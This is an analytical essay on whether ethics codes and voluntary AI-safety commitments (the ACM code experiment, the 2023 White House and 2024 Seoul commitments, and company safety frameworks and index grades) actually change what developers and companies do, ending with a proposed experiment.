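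*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

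Everyone then faced the same 11 dilemmas and either chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The dilemmas came from developers' questions on an online forum, an earlier study of business students, and recent corporate scandals. One was about writing software to cheat a test, much as Volkswagen had done with diesel emissions.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. In the cheating dilemma, 43% of the professionals who had the code and 38% of those who didn't said they would write the software.

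The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, a gap on one dilemma has to be nearly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and larger still after correcting for testing 11 dilemmas. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the comparison measures what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Some dilemmas left little room for the code to change answers. When the choice was between staying late at work and copying company data to a personal drive, 84% of professionals chose to stay late, with or without the code. Participants also reported only what they would do, which may differ from what they do under a deadline.

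How specific the text is also matters. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the code as aspirational guidance for thinking through varied situations, not a rigid set of rules, so it would do badly on the four questions about specificity. The result casts doubt on general principles but is little evidence about a rule such as "report the incident to this office within five days", which leaves the reader much less to interpret. McNamara and colleagues also cite experiments in other fields. Several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect. Boudreau's trial in Bangladesh tested a specific rule, but customers enforced it, so the trial can't show what the wording would have achieved alone.

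One unplanned result is worth following up. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggested that well-known stories might influence developers more than codes do. However, the study didn't assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway. A consortium could easily test the idea by sending half its readers a version of its guidance that included real incidents.

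### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of the items, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

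The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had had only five months.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no such content got the points automatically. The eight that did make it averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model. They averaged 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir gets no credit or full credit, because the paper gives both scores. Averages for the other six commitments ranged from 34% to 64%.

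#### Whether companies kept precise commitments more often

The table takes seven of the 30 indicators and sorts them, roughly, by how definite the original wording was.

| What companies promised | Wording | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Definite | 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | Definite | 15 |
| Have independent experts try to make new models misbehave | Definite | 8 |
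| Cover a list of dangers in that testing, including weapons, hacking and bias | Definite | 2 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

Precise wording doesn't predict compliance. For both precisely and vaguely worded items, compliance ranges from nearly every company to almost none. The benefit to the company seems to be a better predictor, at least at the top of the table. A report on what a model can do also advertises the model, while testing for every danger on a list costs money and may reveal something embarrassing.

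The scores are a poor test of how wording affects conduct, however, because the researchers had to decide for themselves what the vague commitments required. To score "protecting children", for example, they had to choose what would count. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta got the point for working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The same conduct would have scored zero under a stricter rubric.

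Companies judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Salesforce counted its payments to outsiders who find security flaws as compliance, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted releasing information to the public as sharing it with other companies. Wang and colleagues accepted neither claim, though Meta earned its point on other grounds. They recommended that future commitments state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

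#### The Forum's members came top

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. All 16 belonged to the much broader NIST consortium, so membership in it can't explain any of the difference.

Forum members may have scored higher because they are the largest developers of advanced models, with the most staff to do safety work and publish it, rather than because a narrow membership makes companies keep their promises. Some of the commitments made little sense for the other companies, several of which mostly use models built by others. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when the scoring ended. The rubric also gave Forum members a point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, though one point in 30 explains very little of a 33-percentage-point gap.

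Scores show a similar pattern by date of signing. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

### Scores for the 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The commitments mix precise and open-ended promises, which makes them a slightly better test of how wording affects conduct.

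The precise promise was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. That answers all four questions about specificity, because the published document is itself the evidence. The requirements for the framework's contents were less precise. Each company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, but it could choose them itself. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

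Compliance with the precise promise was mediocre. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks such promises, found shortly after the deadline that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the commitment. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The clear wording made their breach obvious without a 30-point rubric, but it didn't make them comply.

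The most recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on six subjects, including "safety frameworks". The institute isn't neutral, because it campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but it leaves the grading to the panel. The table also includes grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

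| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Framework by mid-2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | D+ | D |
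| Z.ai | Yes | None | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | None | Not graded | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F | F |

Meta and xAI are the only companies in the table that the pledge might have prompted to publish a framework. Five of the seven signatories have published one and neither of the two non-signatories has, but three of those five, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had done so by the month of the summit. By 2026, California's SB 53 also gave large developers a legal reason to keep a framework.

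#### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The companies at Seoul never promised to meet those industries' standards, so a framework could meet every Seoul commitment and still score badly.

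The low scores show how much the companies left open. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable test. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, since a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where other industries long ago solved problems such as who makes decisions and who audits them.

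Each company wrote its own framework, so the vagueness did not come from a committee with varied members. A single company that wants to keep its options open can also write a vague framework.

#### Moving the threshold

The promise not to proceed when a risk is intolerable was the most demanding part of the Seoul text and has proved the easiest to weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the 2026 index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't.

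This may not breach the Seoul commitments. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text, which let companies change their approach as the science evolved if they explained the changes publicly. The companies can also argue that if one developer pauses and its rivals don't, a less careful firm will build the dangerous model anyway. That is a reasonable case for making a pledge conditional from the start, but a less convincing reason to change one as developers approach the threshold.

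The underlying weakness is that the same company writes the threshold, measures the model against it and can revise it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies this problem across the developers' voluntary policies. Making a threshold precise helps only a little if the company bound by it can change it. There are also no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

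### What people inside companies do with guidance

Scores measure what a company published, but not whether its staff consulted a consortium's document while writing it. Interviews can help find that out. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes interviews with software companies about how they put well-known ethical principles into practice, for instance through programming tools, codes of conduct or checks on the software. Some companies disregarded professional ethics, and developers lacked tools for turning a principle into something they could build.

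Those interviews predate nearly all of today's guidance on advanced models, but developers in 2025 still lacked templates for reporting their models' impacts, and many didn't know about the attack that the Model Context Protocol's specification warned against. A consortium can fix such problems with forms, software or better publicity. It can do less about people who, like one of Leibowicz's interviewees, think that voluntary commitments don't motivate anyone.

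Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic's public page, which lists each of the company's voluntary commitments and matches it to something the company has done. Many of the pledges overlap, so one practice can satisfy several. The page is useful to outsiders, but a company can fill in a list like that without changing anything, by matching each new promise to an existing practice.

### What a public score can't see

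Suppose four invented companies all promise to test their models for hacking ability, and a researcher later scores them on what they have published.

| Company | Tested before the promise? | Tests now? | Public evidence? | Score | Did the promise change its conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
| Q | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| R | No | Yes | No | 0 | Yes |
| S | No | No | Yes, a policy it ignores | 1 | No |

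The score is 75% because it counts three of the four companies as compliant. Three companies do test their models, but they aren't the same three. The promise changed conduct at only two companies, and the score counts only one of those as compliant.

Company R is a realistic case. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything, and a developer has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some companies that scored zero on securing their weights may therefore have protected them without disclosing how. Company S is harder to detect, because the scorers have to assume that official documents are true. The Future of Life Institute calls this a significant limitation of its own index.

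Company P signed a promise to do what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues did not score any company before it signed, or any company that never signed, so their figures are evidence for the second step on the ladder of practical effect but not the third. Researchers still have a few weeks to collect baseline data for the 2026 White House Accord. If they record now which of the six companies already have a safety team and an outside auditor, they can tell in January what the deadlines added.

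### An experiment that would vary the authors

McNamara and colleagues gave one group of participants a code and the other no code. The scoring studies compare companies that signed the same text. The membership of the body that wrote the guidance does not vary in either design, so neither can show whether people would have followed guidance from a broader body more closely or less closely.

An experiment could vary the breadth of membership in two stages. In the first, researchers would recruit developers' staff, academics and campaigners and assign them at random to drafting groups of eight, half with only developers' staff and half mixed. Each group would have two days to write a rule on reporting AI incidents. Half the groups of each kind would need consensus, and in the rest one editor would decide after hearing everyone. This would separate the effect of membership from that of the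 decision rule. Raters who didn't know who wrote each rule would then apply the four questions.

The drafters would need a financial stake in the rule. In a consortium, a company's employee resists a deadline because it will cost the employer money, but volunteers in a seminar room have no such concern. The researchers could imitate this pressure by giving each developer an invented company to represent and paying a bonus that shrinks as the rule becomes more expensive for that company.

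The second stage would test whether people follow the rules. Each software team would receive one rule and then face a simulated incident, and the researchers would count how many teams filed a complete report on time. They would tell only some teams who had written their rule. If a mixed group's rule did better only among teams that knew its origin, the benefit would come from the group's credibility, whereas an equal benefit among the other teams would come from the wording.

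Such a trial would need about 170 teams per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% compliance with one version and 65% with the other. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so most participants would come from ordinary software firms. They also wouldn't face a lawsuit or a delayed launch in a simulated incident. The first stage is more practical, since 40 drafting groups would take only 320 people. It would also test whether groups with more varied members write vaguer rules, and no company would have to change its practices.
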